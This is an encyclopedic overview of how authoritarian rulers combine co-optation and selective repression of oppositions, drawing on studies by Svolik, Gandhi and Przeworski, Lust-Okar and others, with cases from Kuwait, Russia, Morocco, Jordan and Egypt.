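# Co-optation and selective repression of oppositions by authoritarian regimes

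## What co-optation and selective repression are, and why rulers combine them

Co-optation and selective repression are two ways authoritarian rulers keep potential opponents from removing them. Co-optation means giving a potential opponent benefits or a share of power in return for cooperation or silence. The benefit may be a ministry, a seat in parliament, a government contract or permission to run a legal party. Selective repression means coercing or penalizing chosen opponents while sparing others, as when a ruler jails one party leader and lets another campaign. The opposition here means everyone outside the ruling group who wants to replace the rulers or force them to change course, including parties, movements, unions, religious bodies and prominent individuals.

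### Kinds of autocracy

In an autocracy, or authoritarian regime, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Closed autocracies, such as China and Saudi Arabia, hold no multiparty elections for the top executive office. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections, but on terms that heavily favour the ruler.

Some electoral regimes are competitive authoritarian, meaning that the opposition has a real chance of winning despite unfair terms. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term in 2002. Their definition, reproduced in the Journal of Democracy's *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*, is that people widely regard democratic institutions as the main route to power, but incumbents break the rules too often for the country to meet minimum democratic standards. Autocrats often tolerate this competition because they are weak. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*,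 Levitsky and Way argue that many lack the coercive and organizational capacity to shut it down, and that the alternatives to multiparty elections have little legitimacy anywhere.

Electoral autocracy is now the most common kind of regime in the world. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 57 electoral autocracies among 179 countries and territories at the end of 2025, alongside 35 closed autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies. It uses data from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts to rate political institutions. About 3.8 billion people, 46% of the world's population, live in the 57 electoral autocracies. Eight of these countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, are close enough to the dividing line that they might be democracies, and 13 of the electoral democracies might be autocracies. The category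 is broader than competitive authoritarianism because it includes countries where the opposition has no realistic hope of winning.

### The crowd and the palace

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) divides the dangers facing any autocrat into two problems. The problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between the rulers and the population they exclude from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is that no dictator has enough resources to govern alone, so he needs generals, party officials or business leaders, any of whom may turn on him.

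To see whether regime insiders or the public pose the greater danger to dictators, Svolik gathered data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could clearly establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32 and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, which together make up about a fifth. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. However, Svolik sorts the cases by who removed the leader, so an official who acted because crowds had already filled the streets still counts as an insider, and the two threats overlap more than the totals suggest.

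In Romania in December 1989, for example, Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere in the country, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. Then the protests spread and the army refused to go on using force, so within days he had lost control of both the population and his own soldiers.

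Svolik identifies co-optation and repression as the two instruments rulers use to deal with the problem of control. In Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Asad tried co-optation first. His government froze electricity prices, increased heating-oil subsidies and raised public salaries before the protests began. By late April, it was imprisoning activists and firing live rounds at demonstrators.

Co-optation also moves potential challengers from outside the government to inside it, where most dictators' successors have come from. An opposition leader who accepts a ministry is no longer part of the outside opposition, but he now has an office, a budget and colleagues in the government.

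### Legitimation, repression and co-optation

Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation as well as repression and co-optation.

Legitimation is the process of gaining support, which can be active consent or mere toleration. People give "specific support" in return for results such as growth, order and social security, and "diffuse support" because of what the regime represents, such as an ideology, a religion, the nation or a charismatic leader.

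Gerschewski uses the political scientist Christian Davenport's definition of repression, the "actual or threatened use of physical sanctions" to penalize a target and deter particular activities. He distinguishes high-intensity repression, such as imprisoning an opposition leader or violently breaking up a mass demonstration, from low-intensity repression, such as surveillance, petty harassment or keeping someone out of a job or a university. Exclusion from work or study is not a physical sanction, but it belongs on the list because losing a livelihood also deters people, and selective repression often takes this form.

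Gerschewski defines co-optation as the capacity to tie "strategically-relevant actors" to the ruling elite, by which he mainly means military and business leaders. He classifies benefits for the wider public as specific support. Other scholars define co-optation more broadly. Kavasoglu (2022), in *Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule*, includes any political or material benefit that rulers give specific actors in exchange for support. This broader definition is the one that fits opposition parties, ethnic leaders and loyal districts.

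The supports strengthen one another. When a potential rival takes a post, the opposition has one leader fewer, and repression makes it harder for the remaining leaders to gather followers. Popular rulers can co-opt more easily because people need less persuading to join them. Repression and legitimation fit together least well. Violence can reduce a ruler's public support, which creates more opposition to repress, and Gerschewski describes how this can become a downward spiral. His later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, tests the theory on 45 East Asian regimes and puts more weight on scarcity. No ruler has the resources to satisfy the public, crush the opposition and pay off the elite all at once, and each choice creates problems elsewhere. Co-opting one faction, for example, may alienate another.

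### Why opponents get different treatment

Repression tends to work, at least for a while. Kavasoglu cites research finding that on average it lowers a leader's chance of being overthrown. But he also notes that it can lead to rebellion, coups by disaffected elites, foreign sanctions and a weaker economy that leaves the ruler with less to hand out. Svolik adds that soldiers strong enough to defeat a ruler's enemies are also strong enough to defeat the ruler, and once he depends on them they can demand concessions. The Honduran military, for example, won complete autonomy over its budget and leadership when it let Ramón Villeda Morales take office as president in 1957. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, by contrast, kept his army small and badly equipped.

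Buying off every group doesn't solve the ruler's problem either. Suppose a ruler faces three groups, any two of which could overthrow him together, but none of which could do so alone. Each group has a price for keeping quiet, and repressing each has a cost.

| Group | Cost of buying its silence | Cost of repressing it |
|---|---|---|
| A: moderate party with a large following | 4 | 10 |
| B: trade union federation | 8 | 8 |
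| C: small radical movement | 15 | 5 |

Buying off all three groups would cost the ruler 27, and repressing all three would cost 23. But he only has to neutralize two, because the third would have no partner. If he buys off A for 4 and represses C for 5, he spends 9 and can leave B alone. Part of the saving comes from ignoring one group: even with a single instrument, he would spend only 12 by buying off A and B, or 13 by repressing B and C. The rest comes from using whichever instrument costs less for each group. Moderates with many followers are easy to please but expensive to jail, and the reverse is true of isolated radicals.

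The arrangement is fragile. B is untouched, so if A abandons the deal, A and B together can bring down the ruler. A can use this threat to demand more, up to 8. Beyond that, the ruler does better to deal with B instead. The figures are also calculated as if the groups did not care what happens to one another. If jailing C's leaders outrages A's voters, the ruler must offer A more.

Algeria's government has combined co-optation with selective repression. *Electoral institutions and repression in dictatorships* (Cheng and Noh 2024) describes how the ruling National Liberation Front repeatedly formed coalitions with other parties while the opposition stayed fragmented. In the legislative election of May 2017, 63 parties competed and the ruling coalition won easily. The government often tolerated street protests but continued to detain and torture selected dissidents. Cheng and Noh think electoral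 rules encourage this pattern. Proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote, tends to produce many parties, and a ruler can play them off against each other. Where each district elects a single member, opponents have a reason to unite, and the ruler has more reason to restrict the press and public assembly for everyone.

Elections help a ruler decide which opponents to co-opt and which to repress. Kim, Bernhard and Hicken (2022) point out in *Electoral Volatility and Regime Survival in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* that a ruling party can learn from election results where its support and opposition lie, then appease important opponents with appointments and punish those who keep resisting. But elections can also help discontented people find each other, a risk the ruler must accept to get this information.

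### Why an autocrat's promises are hard to believe

The example assumed that the bargain with A would hold. A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it, and such problems are common in autocracies. In a democracy, a party that the government has cheated can go to court or wait for the next election. Svolik starts from the premise that in a dictatorship no independent authority can enforce an agreement against the dictator, and violence is always available as a last resort.

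Co-optation costs more when opponents doubt the ruler's promises, as the figures in the table can show. Suppose A thinks there is only an even chance that the ruler will deliver, and that it will get nothing if he does not. A promise of 4 is then worth only 2 to A, so the ruler must promise 8. A ruler who keeps his word would pay 8 to A and 5 to repress C, a total of 13, which is also what it costs to repress B and C and promise nothing to anyone. If A trusts him any less, repression alone is cheaper, so even a rich ruler has less use for co-optation when nobody believes his promises.

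The ruler and the co-opted rival each doubt the other, which gives both a reason to strike first. As Kavasoglu notes, the ruler may take back what he gave once the danger has passed, and the rival may use the money and position to conspire against the ruler.

Svolik argues that the threat of removing the dictator can make his promise believable to allies inside the regime. The threat is hard to use because the allies must first notice that he is breaking the promise and then act together, and politics at the top of a dictatorship is secretive. Committees that meet regularly under written rules make cheating easier to notice, but they don't help allies who are too weak to act. Svolik uses this to explain why collective leadership in China constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were firsts among equals, but not Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who were far more powerful than their colleagues.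 His book came out in November 2012. Ten years later, Kavasoglu listed the Chinese Communist Party under Xi Jinping among the parties whose internal rules had become less binding on their leader, as Svolik's argument would predict if the balance of power at the top had shifted.

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, gives political parties and elections a larger role. A dictator who lets a ruling party decide on appointments gives ambitious people a reason to invest in a career there, because their promotion no longer depends on his whim. Kavasoglu objects that many ruling parties don't have this control over appointments, so they cannot guarantee anyone's future. In Cameroon, for example, President Paul Biya regularly overrides the rules that let local branches of his party nominate candidates, and picks loyalists himself.

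Opponents outside the regime are in a worse position than allies because they usually have no troops and no seat on the committee. Their best protection is their remaining ability to cause trouble. A co-opted party therefore has reason to keep its members and its capacity to mobilize, while the ruler has reason to want it to lose both.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Gerschewski points to several datasets that measure repression, among them the Political Terror Scale, which scores countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. But a threat that frightens people into staying at home may leave nothing to record. He found no ready-made indicator for co-optation. Researchers can count the parties in a legislature or track cabinet changes and military spending, but they rely on country experts to judge informal deals, which may matter more. V-Dem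 typically has five or more experts rate each indicator, which guards against one person's bias, but all of them may be unaware of a private payment.

A second difficulty would remain even if every deal were public. Rulers choose their tactics to fit the threat they face, and that threat also affects whether they survive. Suppose 100 rulers are in serious danger and 100 are fairly safe. In the endangered group, 80 make concessions and 30% of them fall, compared with 40% of the 20 who make none. In the safe group, 20 make concessions and 5% of them fall, compared with 10% of the 80 who make none. Concessions lower the risk of falling in both groups. But when the groups are combined, 25 of the 100 rulers who conceded have fallen, compared with 16 of the 100 who did not, and a careless researcher would conclude that concessions bring rulers down.

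Gerschewski describes a way around this problem devised by Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski. They predict how many parties a ruler ought to admit to the legislature from rough signs of the pressure on him, such as whether he is a soldier or a civilian, how often the leadership has changed, which parties he inherited and whether the country has mineral wealth. They then compare the prediction with the number he admitted, and test whether rulers who admitted too few or too many parties lost office sooner. The method is only as good as those signs. If a dictator acts on a secret police report that a general is wavering, for example, the data will not show why he acted.

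## Seats in parliament as payment for cooperation

Gandhi and Przeworski devised their test to study the most visible form of co-optation, the admission of opponents to parliament. The ruler lets an opponent run for a seat and win, or appoints him to one. The seat gives the new member an income, a way into business deals or some influence over policy. In return, he votes for the government's bills or keeps his supporters off the streets. If he stops cooperating, the ruler can bar him from the next election or dissolve parliament. Some parties refuse the offer because they would lose their supporters' trust by accepting it.

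A seat also makes the commitment problem a little easier to solve. Magaloni objects that theories of co-optation, including Gandhi and Przeworski's, treat it as an immediate exchange, which makes sharing power look simpler than it is. But a member of parliament receives benefits month by month and casts votes one at a time, so neither side loses much if the other cheats, although the ruler still decides whether there will be another election.

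The most cynical explanation of these parliaments, according to Good Authority's *What good is a fake legislature*, is that they are window dressing, which lets a ruler claim progress towards democracy, and perhaps obtain foreign aid, without giving up any power. Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, ask why some autocrats would then bother with window dressing. Most autocrats need legislators' votes, which suggests that legislators have something to offer in return for their seats. Using V-Dem's data for 2020, Tavana and York (2025), in *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, find that laws usually or always require the legislature's approval in 78 of 87 autocracies.

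### Money and policy

A ruler can reward cooperation with spoils or policy concessions. Spoils are money, perks and privileges for particular people, and he can hand them out without passing a law. Policy concessions have to become law, and Gandhi and Przeworski argue that negotiating them requires a forum. In a parliament, the ruler controls who gets in, members can make demands without appearing to rebel, and the two sides can bargain without much public scrutiny before they announce a result. King Hussein of Jordan, for example, gave the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, influence over education and social policy in exchange for its cooperation. In Poland, the Communist leader Edward Gierek intended to fill a quarter of the seats with Catholic deputies.

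A ruler can pay for the opposition's cooperation with private benefits or with policy concessions. A government contract enriches the opposition leader who gets it, and his followers may resent him for it. A policy concession, such as a law on schools, also benefits the followers, but it leaves the ruler with a policy he did not want.

In an earlier mathematical model, Gandhi and Przeworski (2006) work out when a ruler would make policy concessions and when he would share spoils. The more he needs people to cooperate, with bankers lending, farmers growing food and scientists doing research, the more he concedes on policy and the fewer spoils he shares. If he fears a rebellion, he gives more of both. A ruler whose revenue comes from oil or minerals needs less cooperation, and in their data mineral exporters did allow fewer parties into parliament. The differences between types of ruler also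 fit the model. Monarchs can govern through a court and generals through an army, and both had legislatures for about 60% of their time in power. Civilian dictators, who have neither, had them for 92.5%.

Giving opponents a forum can backfire. Brazil's military rulers set up two parties in the 1960s, one to support the government and one to act as the official opposition. In 1967 and 1968, those parties rejected a tax bill, a trade bill and an attempt to lift the immunity of a member whom the military wanted to prosecute for insulting the armed forces. Such revolts are rare. Autocrats get more than 96% of their bills passed. Gandhi and Przeworski take this as a sign that the opposition is contained, but note that the figure leaves out any changes members win before a bill reaches the floor. The rate would also be high if rulers withdrew the bills they expected to lose.

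### Whether rulers who admit parties last longer

For their survival test, Gandhi and Przeworski sorted authoritarian rule in 139 countries from 1946 to 1996 into three levels: no parties in parliament, a single party, or several independent parties. Their model correctly predicted the level in 63% of the 3,518 country-years, compared with 37% for always guessing a single party. The table gives the average years in power of 354 rulers who left office alive, sorted by how many parties they admitted and how many they needed to admit given the opposition's strength. The empty cell has too few rulers to average.

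| Parties the ruler admitted | Needed none | Needed one | Needed several |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| One | 10.1 | 9.1 | – |
| Several | 10.1 | 8.8 | 5.3 |

Rulers who admitted at least as many parties into parliament as they needed lasted 8.4 years on average, while those who admitted fewer lasted 3.3 years. Among rulers facing the strongest oppositions, those who admitted several parties lasted nearly three times as long as those who admitted none. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (Wright and Escribà-Folch 2011) also finds that legislatures make dictators more secure.

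The theory does not easily explain why rulers who admitted more parties than they needed lasted longest, 9.4 years compared with 6.9 for those who admitted exactly as many as they needed. If seats are a concession that rulers would rather not make, admitting extra parties should not help them last longer. Gandhi and Przeworski suggest that these rulers also wanted economic cooperation, or were cautious. Timing could be a simpler explanation, because elections take time to organize and a ruler whom soldiers overthrow in his first year may never have held one. Gandhi and Przeworski count 260 country-years with several legal parties but no legislature as having no parties, and most of those were periods of transition, when rulers are probably most vulnerable.

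The five-year gap is also suspiciously large. Gandhi and Przeworski describe parliaments as a defence against outsiders, while royal councils, juntas and party committees deal with rivals inside the regime. But insiders removed more than two-thirds of the leaders in Svolik's data, so a defence that works only against outsiders should have a modest effect on a ruler's time in office. The gap may be this large because parliaments also discourage coups, perhaps by keeping crowds off the streets, or because rulers who were already secure were more willing to open them.

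The theory also predicts that rulers who have the number of parties they need will last equally long whatever threat they face. Among these rulers, however, those with one party lasted 9.1 years, against 6.3 for those with none and 5.3 for those with several. A single party may be better at adjusting policy because it reaches into unions, youth groups and stamp-collecting clubs. It may also be better at watching people or at settling quarrels within the elite. Gandhi and Przeworski do not choose between these explanations, and say they are "far from certain" that their indicators measure what the theory is about.

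### What a seat is worth to its holder

Tavana and York object that Gandhi and Przeworski treat the mere presence of parties in a legislature as evidence that the ruler has co-opted them. A more direct approach is to test each step in the exchange of seats for cooperation separately, starting with whether a seat benefits its holder.

Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, studied China's National People's Congress, where more than 500 deputies were chief executives of companies. He compared companies that had a deputy in the 2008–2012 Congress with companies that did not, weighting the companies without one so that the two groups' finances matched before the Congress began. A seat raised a company's returns by 1.5 percentage points a year and its operating profit margin by 3 to 4 points. For a company with sales of 1 billion yuan, the higher margin means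 another 30 to 40 million yuan of profit a year.

Truex attributes most of the gain to the reputation a seat brings, and less to formal influence over policy. If he is right, much of the payment may cost the treasury nothing, because it comes from customers, lenders and investors who think better of the company. That would help explain why a ruler might prefer to give a seat rather than cash.

Companies matched on their finances may still differ in their political connections. Friends in the Communist Party might have helped an executive both win a seat and earn higher profits. The Congress also has no independent opposition party, so Truex measured the financial benefit of a seat in a legislature of allies and approved business people. He did not test whether the money changed how anyone behaved.

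Paying deputies money may also give the ruler a hold over them. *Corruption and Cooptation in Autocracy*, a study of all 1,034 deputies who sat in Russia's State Duma between 2007 and 2021, argues that deputies who enrich themselves leave behind compromising information, which the regime can use if they step out of line. On this account, opposition deputies who have taken money have a reason to vote with the government more often, because they can no longer safely oppose it.

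### Whether seats reduce protest

In *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, Reuter and Robertson (2015) argue that parliaments help autocrats mainly by distributing spoils, rather than through policy. Important opposition figures get a chance to make money and demobilize their supporters in return. Reuter and Robertson tested this in Russia, using records of leadership positions in 83 regional legislatures and two new datasets of opposition protests. Regions of one country are easier to compare than different countries because they share the same president and national crises. They found less protest where opposition figures held leadership posts.

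The ruling party decides whom to promote, though, and may choose opponents who have already lost interest in protesting. The link to regime survival is also an inference, since Reuter and Robertson say only that co-optation "may" prolong authoritarian rule. In the protest wave of 2011–12, the nationalist Liberal Democrats and the social democratic A Just Russia tended to protest less in regions where they held more leadership posts, but the Communists' protests did not vary with their posts.

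Evidence from outside Russia is consistent with Reuter and Robertson's. In *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, Buckles used data on conflicts that parties started with their governments and found that parties mobilized less after the regime gave them political appointments.

### Whether seats buy votes

Votes are easier to observe than decisions not to protest. Tavana and York used transcripts of Kuwait's National Assembly from 1963 to 2016 to record how each member voted on 3,337 laws, producing about 168,000 entries, including absences. The assembly's 50 elected members voted alongside up to 16 ministers chosen by the Emir, the hereditary ruler, who could dismiss them at any time. The ministers' votes are therefore a good guide to what he wanted. In 2,693 final votes, ministers split between yes and no only five times, all in 1963.

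Elected members sided with the ministers in 92% of the votes they cast. But the assembly passed 26 laws over the ministers' opposition, most often to increase welfare or social spending.

Outsiders cannot see private payments, so Tavana and York used indirect measures. For money, they used the price of oil a month before the vote, assuming that a government with more cash gives more away. For policy, they counted the ministers who came from the member's own ideological group. Kuwait had no formal parties, but groups such as the Muslim Brotherhood, the Salafis and the liberals competed in elections and won seats.

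Within a parliamentary term, a one-standard-deviation rise in the oil price, a fairly typical swing, made members 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote with the ministers. One more minister from a member's own group made him 1.6 points more likely to do so. Members opposed the ministers in only about 8% of votes, so 2.8 points is roughly a third of all opposition.

Tavana and York found that a group's members were 5.3 percentage points more likely to side with the government when a law fell within their own minister's area, as when an education minister's group voted on an education law. Having their ministers present for the vote did not increase support. This suggests that members were voting for laws their minister had helped to shape, rather than responding to pressure from him in the chamber. In 1996, for example, Islamist groups worked with the cabinet to end mixed-sex teaching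 at Kuwait University, which the government had repeatedly refused to do.

There is also some direct evidence of payments. In 2011, a Kuwaiti newspaper reported that someone had deposited 17 million dinars, about $61 million, in one legislator's bank account. Members of ideological groups seem to care somewhat less about money than other members. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil revenue raised their support for the government by 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the rest, although the difference nearly disappears when Tavana and York use the oil price instead of revenue.

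The oil result has other possible explanations. When prices are high, Kuwait's government can also spend more on subsidies and social programmes, so members may support it because their voters are content. Tavana and York allow for this by controlling for inflation, but inflation captures only part of how prosperous people feel. All votes in the same month also share one oil price, so the analysis contains far fewer independent comparisons than its 82,386 votes. The cabinet result is also uncertain because the Emir chose his ministers and may have rewarded groups that were already becoming friendlier.

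The records also leave out bills that never became law. The assembly's speaker usually kept a bill off the floor if it was likely to fail, so the records don't include the most effective opposition, which stopped bills altogether.

### What happens to repression

Rulers who bring opponents into parliament appear to repress more selectively. In *A Dictator's Toolkit*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014) find that co-optation through parties and a legislature leads dictators to restrict civil liberties less, for example by easing censorship, but to torture and imprison people more. They argue that parliament draws potential opponents out of the general public and into an institution where the ruler can see how much support they have. He then has less need for broad restrictions, which make everyone discontented. But a rival can use his seat to build a following, which gives the ruler more reason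 to harm him specifically.

Rivera (2017), in *Authoritarian Institutions and State Repression*, uses data on autocracies from 1976 to 2007 to examine elected legislatures and opposition parties separately. The study finds that elected legislatures reduce abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, while opposition parties increase them. Autocracies with both have less repression than those with opposition parties but no elected legislature.

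Frantz and Kendall-Taylor associate parliaments with more torture and Rivera associates them with less, but this apparent conflict most likely comes from a difference in measurement. As Tavana and York point out, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor measure co-optation by the number of parties in the legislature, which combines two institutions that Rivera keeps separate, opposition parties and elected legislatures. Suppose that opposition parties add 3 points to a scale of abuse and an elected legislature subtracts 2. A regime with both would score 1 point higher than a regime with neither, as Frantz and Kendall-Taylor would expect, but 2 points lower than a regime with parties and no legislature, as Rivera found.

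Rivera argues that parties increase repression because they help people act together. Rivera Celestino (2025) develops this point in *Parties of dissent*, arguing that opposition groups find it hard to communicate and coordinate, and that a party helps them do both, which makes mass protest more likely. Gandhi and Przeworski expect opposition to become tame once it is legal, but leaders can use a party's organization to start protests as well as to call them off.

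Some of the extra repression Rivera finds in autocracies with legal parties and no legislature may come from crises, and would have happened even if parliament had been open. Judging by Gandhi and Przeworski's 260 country-years, these regimes are often in the middle of a crisis. The ruler may have just seized power, or closed parliament in an emergency.

### Cause or symptom of a ruler's strength

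In *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2014), Thomas Pepinsky argues that the circumstances that lead a ruler to open a parliament may also keep him in power, an objection that applies to most of this research. A popular dictator with a loyal army can let opponents sit in parliament because they cannot hurt him, and he would last a long time with or without them. The same problem can instead make concessions look less effective than they are, as in the earlier example of endangered rulers who made them and fell anyway.

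Gandhi and Przeworski's comparison is a partial reply, because it concentrates on rulers who chose the wrong number of parties for their circumstances. If those mistakes were accidental, the comparison would be rather like an experiment. But Gandhi and Przeworski attribute them to poor information, stubbornness and advisers who were afraid to deliver bad news. A ruler with those problems probably makes other mistakes too, any of which could end his rule.

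Boix and Svolik (2009) accept part of the objection. They expect a ruler to abandon power-sharing institutions once he becomes much stronger than his allies, so strength does help determine which institutions exist. But they argue that institutions let the coalition survive in conditions that would otherwise break it up, as long as the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler. The argument applies less clearly to opponents outside the regime.

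Research within a single parliament avoids much of the problem. Kuwait had the same assembly whether oil was cheap or expensive, and world markets influence the price far more than the Emir does. Tavana and York's oil result is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between countries. Money may well buy votes in an existing parliament, but that does not show that having a parliament keeps the ruler in power.

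Kuwait's history fits either view. The country had no working assembly from 1976 to 1981 or from 1986 to 1992. Iraq invaded during the second suspension, and after the occupation many Kuwaitis criticized how their government had behaved. The ruling family held elections in 1992 and invited six elected members into the cabinet. Pepinsky would expect a weakened ruler to make that concession, as would Gandhi and Przeworski, but they would be less likely to agree on whether the family could have kept power without it.

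## Legalizing some opponents while banning others

A ruler can let every opposition party compete for seats in parliament, ban them all, or license some and ban the rest. Ellen Lust-Okar, a political scientist who studies the Arab world, argues that this choice shapes how opponents treat both him and one another. She presented the argument in a 2004 article, *Divided They Rule*, and expanded it into a book, *Structuring Conflict in the Arab World* (2005). In the book, she tries to explain why some parties that could organize mass protests during a long economic crisis choose not to, even though the government is weak.

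### Unified and divided rules

Lust-Okar calls the rules on who may take part in formal politics the "structure of contestation". The structure is unified if the ruler either admits all opponents, within limits he sets, or excludes them all. It is divided if he admits some and excludes others.

Under divided rules, according to Lust-Okar, the legal parties make a bargain with the ruler. They may state their demands, but they commit to keeping the regime stable, and he punishes them severely if they help to start disorder. The groups he excludes are usually the more radical ones, here meaning that they want bigger changes than the moderates do, whether or not they use violence.

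Suppose that as prices rise and jobs disappear, a moderate party can stay quiet, protest alone, or protest alongside a radical group. Staying quiet has a payoff of 0. The reform the party wants is worth 20 to it, but effort and ordinary police harassment reduce its payoff from protesting by 4. A protest has a 30% chance of winning the reform if the party marches alone and a 50% chance if the radicals join and enlarge the crowd.

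Under unified rules, the party gains 2 on average by marching alone (30% of 20, minus 4) and 6 by marching with the radicals. Marching with them brings no extra punishment, because the groups are either both legal and allowed to march together, or both illegal and without a licence to lose.

Divided rules legalize the moderates and ban the radicals. Suppose the moderates value their legal status at 15 and have a 60% chance of losing it if they protest with the radicals. That expected loss of 9 turns their average gain of 6 from joint protest into an average loss of 3, so they do better alone.

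Then the crisis drags on, the government weakens, and either kind of protest becomes 10 percentage points more likely to succeed.

| Rules | Protest | Average gain early in the crisis | Average gain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Alone | 2 | 4 |
| Unified | With radicals | 6 | 8 |
| Divided | Alone | 2 | 4 |
| Divided | With radicals | −3 | −1 |

Under unified rules the party has more reason than before to march with the radicals. Under divided rules it would still prefer to march alone, but it may no longer be able to. The radicals have gained followers because of hardship, and even if they are afraid to start a protest, they will join someone else's. Early in the crisis, when the chance of their joining was perhaps 10%, calling a protest would have gained the party 1.5 on average. If the chance is now 90%, calling one loses it 0.5. The legal party therefore stops calling protests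 just as the government becomes easier to defeat.

Lust-Okar expects an illegal group to face lighter penalties when it marches with a legal one than when it marches alone, so the banned radicals want an alliance that the legal moderates are afraid to join.

Under any rules, moderates may also fear that the radicals will exploit the unrest to take power, which could leave the moderates worse off than under the present ruler. But Lust-Okar assumes that a ruler under pressure will grant the moderates' demands before the radicals' larger ones, and under unified rules this gives moderates a reason to keep escalating until they get what they want.

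The rules also affect which opponents a ruler wants to be strong. Lust-Okar argues that under divided rules, a ruler gains from radicals who are strong enough to frighten the legal parties, so he lets them grow without co-opting them. Under unified rules, he prefers several moderate groups that disagree with one another, and he tries to co-opt the radicals so that any joint demands stay modest. According to *Moroccan Islamists* (Mekouar 2010), the Moroccan authorities used Islamic Youth, a radical organization, against leftists in the universities during the 1970s. A ruler who uses radicals this way runs the risk that they could grow strong enough to overthrow him.

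### Morocco, Jordan and Egypt

King Hassan II of Morocco allowed nationalist and socialist parties and their allied trade unions to operate. He excluded Marxist-Leninist groups and al-Adl wal-Ihsan (Justice and Charity), an Islamist movement that did not accept his supremacy. In 1981, unions led strikes that came close to insurrection, but they played only a marginal role when the government imposed austerity in 1983, according to MERIP's *Trade Unions and Moroccan Politics* (1984). Lust-Okar finds that the legal parties became less willing to mobilize as the crisis continued and the Islamists gained strength, describing them as "capable of mobilizing the masses but unwilling to do so" (quoted in Mekouar).

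But the decline was not steady. Unions called another general strike in December 1990, which ended in deadly riots in Fez. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the government tried more than 400 protesters, and some received sentences of up to ten years. In February 1991, large numbers of Islamists joined a huge march in Rabat against the Gulf War. The legal parties spent much of the following years negotiating with the king over the constitution. This sequence fits the theory, but the repression after each strike could also have discouraged the legal parties, regardless of what the Islamists were doing.

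King Hussein of Jordan banned political parties in 1957 but tolerated the Muslim Brotherhood as a charity. Brynen (1992), in *Economic Crisis and Post-Rentier Democratization in the Arab World*, traces Jordan's economic crisis to the decline in foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad in the late 1980s. Price rises set off riots in April 1989. The king held a parliamentary election that November and legalized both leftist and Islamist parties in 1992. In Lust-Okar's terms, Jordan moved from a unified structure that excluded all opponents to a unified structure that included nearly all of them. As economic hardship continued over the 1990s, Islamist, leftist and Arab nationalist opponents became more willing to act together, including against the 1994 peace treaty with Israel.

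Jordan and Morocco differed in more than their party laws. Jordan's Brotherhood had been on good terms with the monarchy for decades, so leftists there had less reason than Moroccan leftists to fear an Islamist revolution. Egypt makes a better comparison because its rules changed while much else stayed the same. Gamal Abdel Nasser banned all parties. Anwar Sadat brought parties back in the 1970s and let the Brotherhood resume its activities. Lust-Okar classifies the rules under both presidents as unified, and finds that opponents became more willing to challenge the government as economic crises continued. Hosni Mubarak licensed secular parties but not the Brotherhood, and under him the legal opposition became reluctant to press its demands.

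Even so, armed Islamists also fought the Egyptian state for much of the 1990s, which gave secular parties a good reason to avoid them whatever the law said. The classification is also debatable. Sadat never gave the Brotherhood a party licence, and Mubarak often tolerated it in practice. In 1984 and 1987 its candidates even ran on the lists of legal parties, though this cooperation was less dangerous to the regime than a joint march. With so few cases, reclassifying Sadat's Egypt from unified to divided would noticeably weaken the evidence.

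Mekouar accepts most of Lust-Okar's account of Morocco but objects that it treats all loyal parties alike. Some already receive money from the regime and keep quiet, while others accept the king's supremacy but criticize the government loudly as they negotiate their way in. The palace admits these critics over time and encourages new ones to replace them. Ali Yata, the leader of the illegal Communist party, wrote to the king in 1969 to support him over Western Sahara, and the party was legal six years later. The socialists, thousands of whom the regime had arrested in 1963, joined the government in 1998. If Mekouar is right, a legal party can lose its chance of promotion as well as its licence. A banned group also has a reason to become more moderate, since the ruler may one day let it in.

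### Evidence from 13 Arab countries

The Arab Opposition Power Relations dataset covers 13 countries from 2005 to 2016 and sorts the opposition in each into four groups, two secular and two Islamist. Each group has a yearly rating on a seven-point scale from "repressed" to "monopoly" of power, for a total of 624 ratings. Legal recognition without power is the most common rating, at 43.5%, followed by informal toleration at 25.4% and repression at 19.8%.

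Regimes repressed liberal secularists, who support including Islamists in politics, in 33% of the ratings of that group, and Islamists who accept democratic rules in 29%. They repressed secularists who want to exclude rivals such as Islamists in only 5%, and Islamists whose commitment to democracy is doubtful in 12%. The groups best able to work together across the religious divide were therefore repressed most often, as one would expect if rulers want to keep their opponents apart. But those groups may also have pushed hardest for free elections, which would be reason enough to repress them.

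Islamist groups whose commitment to democracy was doubtful were informally tolerated in 48% of their ratings and legally recognized in only 29%. This is consistent with Lust-Okar's prediction that rulers will let radicals grow without bringing them into the system, but it is only weak support because the ratings describe how regimes treated these groups, not why.

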